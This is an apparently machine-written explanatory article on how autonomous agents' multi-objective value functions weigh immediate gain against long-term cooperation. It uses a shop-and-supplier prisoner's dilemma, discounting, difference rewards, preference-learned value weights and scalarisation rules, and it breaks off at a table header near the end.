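# How autonomous agents weigh short-term gains against long-term cooperation: value functions with several objectives

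## What does an agent weigh when it trades gain now against cooperation later?

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine that a program controls, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many of its choices are between an immediate gain and a relationship that would be worth more over time, and most of these choices also leave someone else better or worse off. A value function is the whole rule that scores or ranks the possible actions by their expected effects, and the agent takes the highest-ranked action. Decision analysis, game theory and machine learning all bear on how such a rule should weigh money, harm to others and the prospect of future cooperation.

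### A shop and its supplier

Suppose an agent buys stock for a small shop. A supplier has agreed to deliver good stock, and the shop has agreed to pay on delivery. The agent could do better this week by accepting the goods, disputing the invoice and keeping the cash. The supplier is too small to fight over one invoice, but it can easily sell to someone else next month.

The economic effects of squeezing the supplier are changes in money and time. The shop keeps more cash but spends an hour on quarrelsome correspondence. The social effects are what other people and agents gain or lose, here mostly the supplier's lost income. The collaborative effects are changes in what the two parties can do together afterwards. A supplier that still trusts the shop will set aside its best stock and take an order over the phone, while one that doesn't will want a deposit and a contract. Both sides bear those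 coordination costs.

These categories overlap. The supplier's loss is a social effect, but if it makes the supplier stop delivering, it also has a collaborative effect, and an economic one once the shelves are empty. An action can also be good in one category and bad in another. A shop and a supplier on excellent terms might collude to keep prices high, which would benefit them but harm customers.

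Muller (2018), in *Economics of Human-AI Ecosystem*, lists financial, ethical, emotional and symbolic value, among other kinds, and pairs each with a cost. Lost reputation, for instance, is an ethical cost. He worries that an agent with a narrow view of place and time will minimise cost and neglect the long-term consequences, often at the expense of those it deals with. Muller gives no units for these values and did not test the list, so it is more useful as a reminder of what a cost figure can omit than as evidence of how agents behave.

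### The terms, with numbers

Some invented numbers make the vocabulary exact. Suppose the stock is worth 1 point to the supplier and 2 to the shop, and the cash is worth 1 in the shop's till and 2 to the supplier, which needs it for materials. If the agent honours the deal, each side ends with 2. If it squeezes, the shop has both the stock and the cash, which makes 3, and the supplier has 0. If the agent never places the order, each side keeps what it had, worth 1. (Getting such points out of real invoices and delivery records is a problem of its own.)

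*The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) defines an **agent** as anything present in the world and able to act in it, whether a human, a robot or a piece of software. By that definition, the supplier is also an agent. When two agents each choose between two moves, there are four possible outcomes.

An **objective** is one thing the agent's actions are scored on. The shop's own gain can be one objective and the supplier's gain another. Squeezing instead of honouring changes the first by 3 − 2 = +1 and the second by 0 − 2 = −2.

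A **reward vector** lists one reward for each objective without adding them up. Honouring gives (2, 2), squeezing gives (3, 0) and placing no order gives (1, 1), where the first number is the shop's gain.

An option is **Pareto-optimal** when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Placing no order fails this test because honouring scores 2 against its 1 on both objectives. Honouring and squeezing both pass, so the test can't decide between them. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe this as a partial ordering in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, and explain that choosing between the remaining options requires information about which objectives matter more.

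The **value function** weighs the shop's gain against the supplier's. If the shop's gain counts in full and the supplier's has a weight of 0.6, honouring scores 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 and squeezing scores 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 3, so the agent pays its bill. At a weight of 0.4, honouring scores 2.8, so the agent squeezes the supplier instead. Turning a vector into a single number like this is called scalarisation, and a weighted sum is the simplest way to do it. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a natural condition on such rules that more reward on one objective should not lower the score unless another objective suffers. Under that condition, some Pareto-optimal option always reaches the top score, though a large problem may have far too many Pareto-optimal options to compute.

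A **discount factor** is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each time step until the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a payoff of 2 next week is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today, and the same payoff in two weeks is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62.

An agent needs one ranking in the end, but keeping the vector of separate estimates helps people find out why it made a choice. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that smashes a vase. If the owner asks why it didn't swerve, an agent with a single score can answer only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. An agent with separate estimates could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object that the estimate was wrong because the dog was nowhere near, or that the weighting was wrong because a bumped dog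 matters less than a broken vase. Similarly, if the shop's owner is told only that "honouring scored 0.2 less", the owner can't tell whether the agent misjudged the supplier or gave the supplier's losses little weight.

One term needs a warning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, "value function" has a narrower meaning. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations. The value function of a policy is the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts from state $s$ and follows that policy:

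$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_t = s\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r$ the reward at each step. With several objectives, $r$ and $V$ both become vectors. For a shop that earns 2 a week for three weeks and then closes, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. This sum is a forecast of reward, and it takes as given what earns reward. Raising the weight on the supplier's losses changes what the agent pursues, whereas improving the forecast only makes the agent better at pursuing it. The forecast is therefore called "expected return" from here on, and "value function" keeps its wide sense of the whole rule. Hayes and colleagues use "utility function" for the part of that rule that combines the objectives.

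### When the supplier chooses too

So far the supplier has only received what the agent dealt out. In fact it can cheat as well, by shipping worthless seconds and keeping the good stock. If the shop pays anyway, the shop is left with 0 and the supplier has stock and cash, 3. The full set of results, with the shop's payoff first, looks like this:

| | Supplier cooperates (ships good stock) | Supplier defects (ships seconds) |
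|---|---|---|
| **Shop cooperates (pays)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Shop defects (withholds payment)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition: defecting on a cooperator must pay more than mutual cooperation, which must pay more than mutual defection, which must pay more than cooperating with a defector. Here the payoffs are 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. The entry also derives this structure from an exchange between two people who each own a cap and prefer the other's. If each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the four payoffs match those in the table.

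Suppose the two meet only once. If the supplier ships good stock, the shop gets 3 by withholding payment and 2 by paying. If the supplier ships seconds, the shop gets 1 by withholding and 0 by paying. Withholding is better by 1 either way, so the shop's agent doesn't need to guess what the supplier will do. The same reasoning holds for the supplier. Neither miscalculates, yet both defect and get 1 each, the only one of the four results that is not Pareto-optimal. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other side's by 2, so when both defect, each gets 1 less than if both had cooperated.

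The table shows each side's own gain, before any value function is applied. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) describes a psychological theory in which people start from the payoffs the situation gives them (the "given" matrix), adjust them for what others receive, for equality or for later consequences, and act on the result (the "effective" matrix). An agent that weights the supplier's gain at 0.6 has the same given matrix as a selfish agent but a different effective matrix. The argument for defection holds only if the agent still acts on 3, 2, 1 and 0 after that adjustment.

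The prisoner's dilemma is the most severe kind of social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Van Lange and colleagues also include some milder cases, where defection is tempting only sometimes. If the shop and the supplier each earned 1.5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, perhaps because stolen goods are hard to resell, each would do better by cooperating with a cooperator, which earns 2. Each would then defect only if it expected the other to defect. Such a pair lacks assurance about each other, and changing how much either one values the other's income may not address that.

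The table also reduces cooperation to a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that in real dilemmas cooperativeness is a property of policies, or ways of behaving over time. Honouring a deal means inspecting the goods fairly, inventing no complaints and paying on time. One late payment might be part of a policy of squeezing the seller, or it might be due to a bank holiday.

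### Now against later, and mine against yours

The shop's choice involves two conflicts, which Van Lange and colleagues call temporal and social. The temporal conflict is between the shop's gain now and its gain later, and the social conflict is between the shop's gain and the supplier's. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Defecting tends to benefit the defector quickly and harm everyone more slowly.

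The conflict between present and future rewards and the conflict between individual and group can occur separately. In *Social Traps* (1973), Platt put "one-person traps" in a class of their own. Smoking, for example, is pleasant today and may cause lung cancer decades later, and no one else need be involved. His group traps, which include the prisoner's dilemma, involve a personal reward and a collective loss, but not necessarily a delay. Van Lange and colleagues give an example with almost no delay, in which a town has no fireworks because residents don't contribute to them.

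The shop can face a conflict between present and future gain even if its agent gives no weight to the supplier's welfare. Suppose the agent values only the shop's own gain over three weekly orders, and the supplier responds to a squeeze by shipping flawed goods from then on, so that each side gets 1 in each later week. At a discount factor of 0.9, honouring the deal is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 and squeezing is worth 3 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 4.71. At 0.3, honouring is worth 2 + 0.6 + 0.18 = 2.78 and squeezing is worth 3 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 3.39. The agent therefore pays its bills only if it is patient enough, and how patient it must be depends on the payoffs and on how long the trade may last.

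Now suppose the supplier is retiring and this is its last delivery. Paying yields the shop 2 and withholding yields 3 at every discount factor, so being more patient doesn't give the shop a reason to pay. An other-regarding preference can, because it means the shop's value function gives weight to what others receive. With these payoffs, any weight above 0.5 is enough, because the shop gains 1 by withholding and the supplier loses 2.

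Ordinary trade involves both conflicts, and cooperation benefits both the shop's future and the supplier. Someone who watches the agent pay promptly for a year therefore can't tell whether it is patient or considerate, but whether it pays for the last order would show which. The distinction also matters to a designer, because raising the discount factor doesn't protect a retiring supplier, while giving weight to the supplier's income can keep even a very short-sighted agent honest.

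Learning agents that trade gain now against cooperation later face two separate difficulties, collective action and temporal credit assignment. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short period but harms the group over a long one. In one game, Harvest, five agents gather apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster near other unpicked apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Collective action is difficult because restraint by one agent leaves more for the others to take. Temporal credit assignment is difficult because the agent has to connect a bare patch with picking that earned a high reward long before. An agent that valued its neighbours' apples as much as its own could still fail to make that connection. The study's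 standard learning agents, which pursued only their own reward, did not find a good outcome for the group.

### Where these questions come from

The idea of scoring an option on several objectives and making the trade-offs explicit comes from multi-attribute decision analysis. Its standard text, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), covers decisions made under uncertainty by a single decision maker, so a supplier would count as one more uncertain circumstance.

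Game theory added a second decision-maker. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of Flood's report and pointed out that a game with no fixed end can be treated as one with a constant chance of stopping, or equally as one with a constant discount on later payoffs. Howard Raiffa, the decision analyst, was running informal experiments on the same game at about that time. But a player in these games usually has a single payoff, so the games don't show any trade-offs between objectives that went into that number.

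Multi-objective reinforcement learning splits the single reward into separate objectives. Hayes and colleagues criticize the usual practice of combining everything into one reward, watching what the agent does and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. For a reservoir that has to produce power, irrigate fields and prevent floods, engineers who work this way have to guess at trade-offs that a government ought to make. Most research on multi-objective learning still concerns one agent. Rădulescu argues that most real problems have several agents and several objectives at once, and that the combination is harder than either part. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a bad result but a stable one, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Rădulescu and her co-authors found that there may be no stable result when each agent judges its average results on several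 objectives by a rule more complicated than a weighted sum.

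## How can economic, social and collaborative effects be turned into scores?

Money is the easiest effect to score. If the agent squeezes the supplier, the shop earns £30 on this order and the supplier loses £40. If the agent honours the deal, each side earns £20. On this order alone, squeezing the supplier earns the shop £10 more.

The collaborative effect is that a squeezed supplier is less likely to come back. Suppose the chance that each deal leads to another (the continuation probability) is 0.5 after squeezing and 0.9 after honouring, and each further deal earns the shop 20. If the trade has no fixed end, the shop can expect 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 further deal after squeezing and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 after honouring. (In general, a continuation probability of $p$ gives $p/(1-p)$ expected further deals.) Squeezing is therefore worth 30 + 20 × 1 = 50 to the shop, and honouring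 is worth 20 + 20 × 9 = 200.

The totals look very different if the shop's lease is about to run out:

| Further deals possible | Squeezing | Honouring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 |
| At most one | 30 + 10 = 40 | 20 + 18 = 38 |
| At most two | 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 | 20 + 18 + 16.20 = 54.20 |
| No limit | 50 | 200 |

Squeezing wins by 2 if at most one further deal is possible, but honouring wins if two are. An invoice doesn't show the limit on further deals or the 0.9, and the open-ended total is very sensitive to the 0.9. Honouring would be worth 400 at 0.95, but at 0.6 it would only tie with squeezing at 50.

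### Counting the same deals twice

The scores of 40 for squeezing and 38 for honouring already include the value of trust, which raises the chance of the next deal from 0.5 to 0.9 and so is worth 18 − 10 = 8 to the shop. If a designer feels that these scores undervalue a good relationship and adds another 8 for "trust", honouring rises to 46 and beats squeezing, but only because the same possible deal is counted twice. The designer may have a good reason to want the deal honoured. Perhaps the lease will be renewed after all, or perhaps the supplier's welfare should count. But a trust bonus doesn't show which reason the designer has, so nobody can check it.

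Trust does deserve its own entry for effects that the deals leave out, such as time saved on paperwork. The shop can price that time if the 20 per deal doesn't already include it. One test for any remaining value is to imagine that trust rises while every deal, price and hour of work stays the same. If the owner wouldn't care, trust needs no further score.

The supplier's loss can be entered without double counting, because it falls on someone else and no part of the supplier's 40 is included in the shop's 30 or in its lost future deals. It should stay in its own column and cover the same period as the shop's. If each further deal also earns the supplier 20, then with at most one further deal the reward vectors are (40, −30) for squeezing and (38, 38) for honouring. Adding the two columns at this stage would give the supplier's pounds the same weight as the shop's without anyone having decided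 to do so.

### Scoring one agent's part in a joint result

When several agents earn a result together, it isn't obvious how much to credit to each. Suppose one agent buys the shop's stock, another sets prices and a third arranges deliveries, and together they bring in 100 a day. Without the pricing agent, the other two would bring in 70. The pricing agent's **difference reward** is the group's result with the agent minus the result without it, 100 − 70 = 30. In symbols,

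$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $z$ is everything that all the agents do, $z_{-i}$ is the same history with agent $i$ taken out, and $G$ scores the group's result.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, studied this score under the name "Wonderful Life Utility", with teams of planetary rovers in mind. They wanted an agent that raises its own score to raise the group's result too, and to be able to tell which of its actions did so. The term that the formula subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so any change of action that adds 5 to the agent's score also adds 5 to the group's result. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

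The smallest example has two agents and two tokens, worth 5 and 10. Suppose agent 2 grabs the 10, which agent 1 would have reached a step later. The group collects 10 and would have collected 10 without agent 2, so agent 2 scores 0. If agent 2 instead takes the 5, the group collects 15 and agent 2 scores 15 − 10 = 5. A selfish score, which counts only the agent's own tokens, would be 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. The score covers a whole sequence of moves, so the correction can come late. In the first case, agent 2 gets +10 when it grabs the token and −10 a step later, when agent 1 would have picked it up.

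Tumer and Agogino then simulated 40 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Selfish agents crowded into the richest corner and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents rewarded with the whole team's total learned slowly, and their results worsened quickly as teams grew, since one agent's moves barely affect the total in a large team. Agents with difference rewards did much better. The best results, close to optimal, came from a variant that compares the agent's move with an average of its possible moves instead of with what would happen if the agent were absent. Selfish agents improved on a map with plenty of medium-value tokens near the best ones, so the advantage of difference rewards depends on how much the agents get in each other's way.

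In a simulation, the experimenter can rerun the day without one agent. In the shop, nobody observes the day without the agent, so the 70 is an estimate. An error that is the same for every action wouldn't change which action scores highest, but it would misstate the agent's contribution. Difference rewards also needn't add up to the group's result. If the shop earns nothing unless it has both the buying agent and the delivery agent, each scores 100 on a day when the shop earns 100. These scores are suitable for training the agents, but not for dividing the earnings between them.

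### Charging for coordination, crediting future yield

Working together takes messages, time and computing. Stephens and Salawu (2025), in *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies*, propose a penalty for this. Their agents maximise

$$P - \lambda \cdot \text{CollabCost}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the agents carry out the actions that reach the goal, CollabCost adds up delay, computing and complexity, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that sets how much those costs matter. Say the shop's agent can exchange ten messages with the supplier's agent to confirm an order, which raises the chance of a correct delivery from 0.90 to 0.95. At $\lambda$ = 0.002 per message the penalty is 0.02, so confirming scores 0.93 and is worth doing. At $\lambda$ = 0.01 it scores 0.85 and isn't.

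Stephens and Salawu give no value for $\lambda$ and ran no experiment, so the formula includes coordination costs but doesn't measure them. Money might be a better common unit. If a correct delivery is worth £20 to the shop, raising the chance of one by 0.05 is worth £1, so the ten messages are worth sending if each costs less than 10 pence. The shop must leave these costs out of its ordinary expenses, or it will count them twice.

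A relationship or an asset that pays off later needs an estimate of its future yield. Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, use one in a test for language-model agents, which trade resources, convert them into other resources and bid for long-term assets in an economy taken from a board game. The formula values an agent's position at roughly

$$\sum_j w_j r_j + Y\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\right)$$

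The first term adds up the agent's resources, with each amount $r_j$ multiplied by its listed value $w_j$. In the second term, $Y$ is an estimate of what the agent's converters produce in a turn, $N$ is the number of turns left and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an asset costs 8 and yields 3 a turn, and the discount factor is 0.9. With three turns left, the asset is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, so it is just worth buying. With two turns left, it is worth 5.7, which is less than it costs. Real agents have to guess the yield, and in the game logs that Feng and colleagues reviewed, some agents made moves that looked sensible each turn but bought productive assets too late to benefit.

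In the same logs, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, traded resources with a listed value of 3 for one "Ship" with a listed value of 1. Feng and colleagues count this as a valuation error, and it may well be one. But agents use Ships to bid for new assets, and neither term of the formula counts the yield of an asset that a Ship might win. Trading more than the listed value for a Ship could therefore be reasonable, but comparing the trade with the listed values can't show how much more.

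### Learning what matters from people's choices

One way to weigh the supplier's losses against the shop's gains is to infer the weight from the owner's choices, since no standard value exists. In the case with at most one further deal, honouring the deal costs the shop 2 and leaves the supplier 68 better off. An owner who honours it therefore gives the supplier's money a weight of more than 2/68, or about 0.03. An owner who would still honour it at a cost of 34 gives it a weight above 0.5. Each choice only puts a bound on the weight, but enough choices narrow it down.

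An agent can combine objectives only if the options already have a score on each one. For a value like comfort or fairness, someone first has to rank the options by how well each fits that value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, call this ranking the value's **grounding**. A value system adds the relative importance of the values to a person or group, which they represent as weights that sum to 1.

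The researchers tested the idea on 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose nine times between two routes, making 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers chose and defined the values, and the travellers never stated a view on them. A faster route was better on time efficiency, a cheaper one on cost efficiency, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter interval was more comfortable. When one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter interval, as in 28% of cases, the researchers left open which was more comfortable.

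A neural network was then trained to score each route on each value, with matching those rankings as the first priority. The Bradley–Terry model converted differences in weighted score into predicted choices. Two routes with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a route that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. To group the travellers, the algorithm repeatedly assigned each one to the set of weights that best matched their choices, then refitted the scores and weights.

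A single set of weights matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, where guessing would match half. It put practically all its weight on comfort. That doesn't mean that Swiss travellers ignore time and money. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect, the model probably used the 28% of cases where comfort was open to absorb whatever else drove people's choices. With three groups the match rose to 84.5%:

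| Travellers (average of ten runs) | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The best evidence that these groups are real comes from trip purpose, which was not given to the algorithm. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. Still, a plain model with no separate values matched about 96% of choices. Its internal scores had little to do with time, cost or comfort, so the researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy to get weights that a person can read.

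An agent that acts over many steps needs more than a ranking of finished options. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions. Its algorithm learns a reward for each value, and a set of weights and a policy for each group. All the people were simulated, with 15 firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs and 28 drivers who weighed arrival, safety and comfort.

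For the firefighters, the older method matched 91.5% of comparisons that it hadn't trained on, but policies trained on its rewards scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies covers the good trade-offs. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. The older method had learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and its rewards went wrong once an agent started acting on them. The new algorithm keeps collecting comparisons of what the agent currently does. It matched 96.8%, and its policies scored about 39. A shop owner's past choices could mislead an agent in the same way if the agent finds a course of action that the owner never had to judge. Real people might find it tiresome to be asked so often, and the researchers list reducing the number of questions as future work.

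### Units and normalisation

The effect of a weight depends on the unit of the score it multiplies. Suppose the owner gives the supplier's money a weight of 0.01. With at most one further deal, squeezing scores 40 − 0.30 = 39.70 and honouring scores 38 + 0.38 = 38.38, so the agent squeezes. If the shop's software then starts recording the supplier's results in pence, as −3,000 and 3,800, they count a hundred times as much at the same weight. Squeezing now scores 40 − 30 = 10 and honouring scores 38 + 38 = 76, so the agent honours the deal.

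The usual remedy is to normalise, for instance by rescaling each objective so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The result then no longer depends on whether money is counted in pounds or pence, but it can be just as odd. The shop's 40 for squeezing and 38 for honouring become 1 and 0, and the supplier's −30 and 38 become 0 and 1. With equal weights the two options tie, although the shop stands to lose only 2 and the supplier 68. Adding the option of placing no order, which earns both sides 0, breaks the tie even though nobody would choose it. The shop's scale now runs from 0 to 40, so honouring gets 0.95 on it and beats squeezing overall by 0.975 to 0.5. It seems safer to fix the scale in advance, for example by letting 100 pounds count as 1 for either side whatever the options are.

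Other kinds of rescaling lose information. In the driving simulation, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cut off learned rewards at −100 and 100 to keep the numbers manageable, so any two results beyond the same limit would count as equal. Tumer and Agogino express a score as the percentage of the agent's possible moves that would have done worse. This makes different scores comparable, but a move that narrowly beats 60% of the others gets the same figure as one that beats them by a wide margin.

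Rankings alone don't determine the scale either. The supplement to the rail study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gives an example with three options. A is best on the first value, B on the second, and C is in the middle on both. A person prefers A to B and B to C. If the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce that preference. If C instead scores (0.3, 0.7), the rankings on each value stay the same, but no weights work, because preferring A to B requires more weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires less. The problem also appeared in the rail data, where the match fell from 80.7% to 75.0% when the researchers fixed the scores for each value before fitting the weights.

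### Comparing and combining people

Even when both effects are measured in pounds, the supplier's £40 may matter more than the shop's £40, since the supplier may need the money more. Any method that adds up effects on different people has to assume how much an effect on one person counts relative to the same effect on another, and this assumption is easy to miss.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine people's value systems without forcing everyone into one. Each person starts with a table that scores every option on every value, a set of weights, and a tolerance for how far an agreement may differ from their own view. At each step, people move towards the positions of those they are linked to, while a pull back towards their starting point gradually weakens. Links break when two positions are too far apart. People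 who remain linked end up sharing a value system.

They applied this to 876 residents of a Dutch municipality, who had judged six energy policies and given their reasons. They set everyone's tolerance based on how much participants differed from one another. At the largest tolerance, everyone formed one group. At the median difference there were 8 groups, and at the lowest quartile there were 45, many with a single member. With 8 groups, one group's favourite policy, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country, was another group's last choice. A single average would have hidden this disagreement. The same method split 36 European countries into one, then two, then eleven groups as the tolerance shrank.

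Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an individual's "utility" as how close an agreement is to that person's own value system. They report substantially higher utility than methods that produce one agreement, but people in smaller, like-minded groups will almost inevitably be closer to their group's view. Nobody asked the residents whether they accepted the agreements or would be better off under them.

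Within a group, the method maximises the sum of these utilities, so it compares one person's utility with another's. A person loses utility faster on values to which they give more weight. In the researchers' example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average rating is 3.5. If all four had to agree on a rating, the formula would give about 3.1, because the friend with a weight of 0.6 has about three times as much influence as the one with 0.3 and four times as much as the one with 0.2. People who care more about safety therefore have more influence over the group's rating of how safe a car is, which is partly a question of fact.

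## How are the scores combined into one choice?

Once every option has a score on every objective, the agent still needs a rule that turns the scores into a ranking. Suppose the shop and its supplier can run the next season in three ways. Under policy A, the shop keeps the whole profit of 10. Under policy B, the supplier keeps it. Under policy C, they share the work and the profit, but the extra coordination costs 2, so each gets 4. As pairs of (own gain, partner's gain), the policies are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another makes one side worse off. Many people would choose C, if only because both sides get something.

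### The compromise that a weighted sum misses

If the shop's gain has a weight of $w$ and the supplier's gain has a weight of $1-w$, then A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C scores 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 5, and C is never chosen, whatever the weights.

On a graph of the two gains, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it. C is in a concave region of the Pareto front, which is the set of all Pareto-optimal results. An option at (6, 6) would lie above the line, and a weighted sum would select it for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

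A designer who tunes the weight would see a sudden jump. At $w$ = 0.51 the agent chooses A, at 0.49 it chooses B, and finer tuning never produces anything in between. The designer might well conclude that no compromise exists. (A fixed weight can also be overwhelmed when the stakes on the other objective rise.)

Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this by measuring how far each option falls short of an ideal point. It selects the option with the smallest value of

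$$\max_o \; w_o\,|z_o - x_o|$$

where $x_o$ is the option's score on objective $o$, $z_o$ is the ideal score and $w_o$ is the weight. Take (10, 10) as the ideal and 0.5 as each weight. A falls short by 0 and 10, so its largest weighted shortfall is 5, and the same goes for B. C falls short by 6 on both objectives, which gives 3, so C wins. It keeps winning as long as the weight on the shop's gain is between 0.375 and 0.625.

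The formula depends only on the worst shortfall. An option at (4, 9) would tie with C, although it is much better for the supplier and no worse for the shop. The rule therefore needs a tie-break to guarantee a Pareto-optimal choice.

Learning agents don't always find the compromises that a rule allows. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared methods of multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine takes longer to reach more valuable treasure. The version used has ten Pareto-optimal routes on a concave front. With 11 different weightings, the weighted sum ended up with only the two routes at the extremes. Chebyshev scalarisation ended up with three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated score vectors for each move instead of one combined number, found nine.

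The difference had little effect on the hypervolume, a common quality measure based on how much of the space of possible scores the solutions cover. The hypervolume was 778 for the weighted sum, 779 for Chebyshev and 802 for Pareto Q-learning. A set of solutions can therefore score high on this measure with two good extremes and no compromises between them.

The ranking changed in Four-Room, a larger maze with three kinds of object to collect. The weighted sum found more solutions there than Chebyshev did (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the discussion). Pareto Q-learning didn't scale to a maze of that size. Shah and Jeewa also saw agents find good solutions with either formula and later lose them.

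Under any rule other than a weighted sum, the best next move can depend on past gains. If the shop has earned 6 so far and the supplier nothing, a rule based on the worst shortfall favours a move that helps the supplier. If the totals are reversed, it favours a move that helps the shop. An agent that observes only the present situation can't tell these cases apart. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) deals with this in some of its tests by adding running totals to what the agent observes.

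### Minimums and strict priorities

A more direct way to reach C is to require at least 3 for the supplier and then maximise the shop's gain. Only B and C meet the requirement, and C earns the shop more. The owner has to set a minimum, but doesn't have to decide how much of the shop's money is worth one pound of the supplier's.

A small change in the minimum can greatly change the result. With a minimum of 4.1, C fails too and only B is left, so requiring 0.1 more for the supplier lowers the shop's score by 4. Gains to the supplier above the minimum also don't affect the choice. At a minimum of 3, the rule would prefer (4.1, 3) to (4, 4), taking 1 from the supplier to give the shop 0.1.

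Suppose the only options are A and (9, 2), neither of which gives the supplier the minimum of 3. A hard constraint excludes both, so the agent has to stop or ask for help. A thresholded lexicographic rule puts getting as close to the minimum as possible ahead of the shop's gain, so the agent selects (9, 2). The agent can keep working, but the supplier is no longer guaranteed the minimum.

A plain lexicographic rule, which has no threshold, ranks options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. It chooses B if the supplier's gain comes first and A if the shop's gain does, but never C. A penny's difference on the first objective outweighs any amount on the second, and since estimated gains hardly ever tie exactly, the second objective would almost never matter. Thresholds help because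 they treat everything above the minimum as a tie.

Thresholds can also get in the way of learning. In Breakable Bottles, one of the simulations that Smith and colleagues used, an agent delivers bottles and sometimes drops and breaks one. With a threshold on breakages, the agent's random exploration could make every way of finishing the delivery look too risky. In some runs, its progress on deliveries levelled off around the 2,000th attempt and recovered only around the 4,000th.

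### Soft maximin

A maximin rule ranks options by their worst score. It selects C, whose smaller gain is 4 while A's and B's are 0, but it sees no difference between (4, 4) and (4, 400). Smith and colleagues wanted a softer rule that still responds to large gains. Their best performer, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms each score and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

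Each additional unit of gain adds less to the score than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. Option A scores ln 11 + 0 = 2.40 and option C scores 2 × ln 5 = 3.22, so the agent chooses C.

This formula can give losses far more weight than gains. If the supplier loses 3, its term is $1 - e^{3}$, or about −19.1, and the shop would have to gain about 194 million to make up for it. If the same money is measured in hundreds, the loss becomes 0.03, and a gain worth 3.1 in the old units is enough. A designer who adopts SFELLA therefore affects how loss-averse the agent is by choosing the unit, perhaps without noticing.

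The researchers compared SFELLA with a tuned thresholded lexicographic rule and an equal-weight sum on four small grid worlds. The agents received one reward for progress and one for avoiding side effects. The researchers then scored them on a separate measure that penalised lasting damage. Each cell gives the average score during learning, then the score after it:

| Task | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Equal-weight sum |
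|---|---|---|---|
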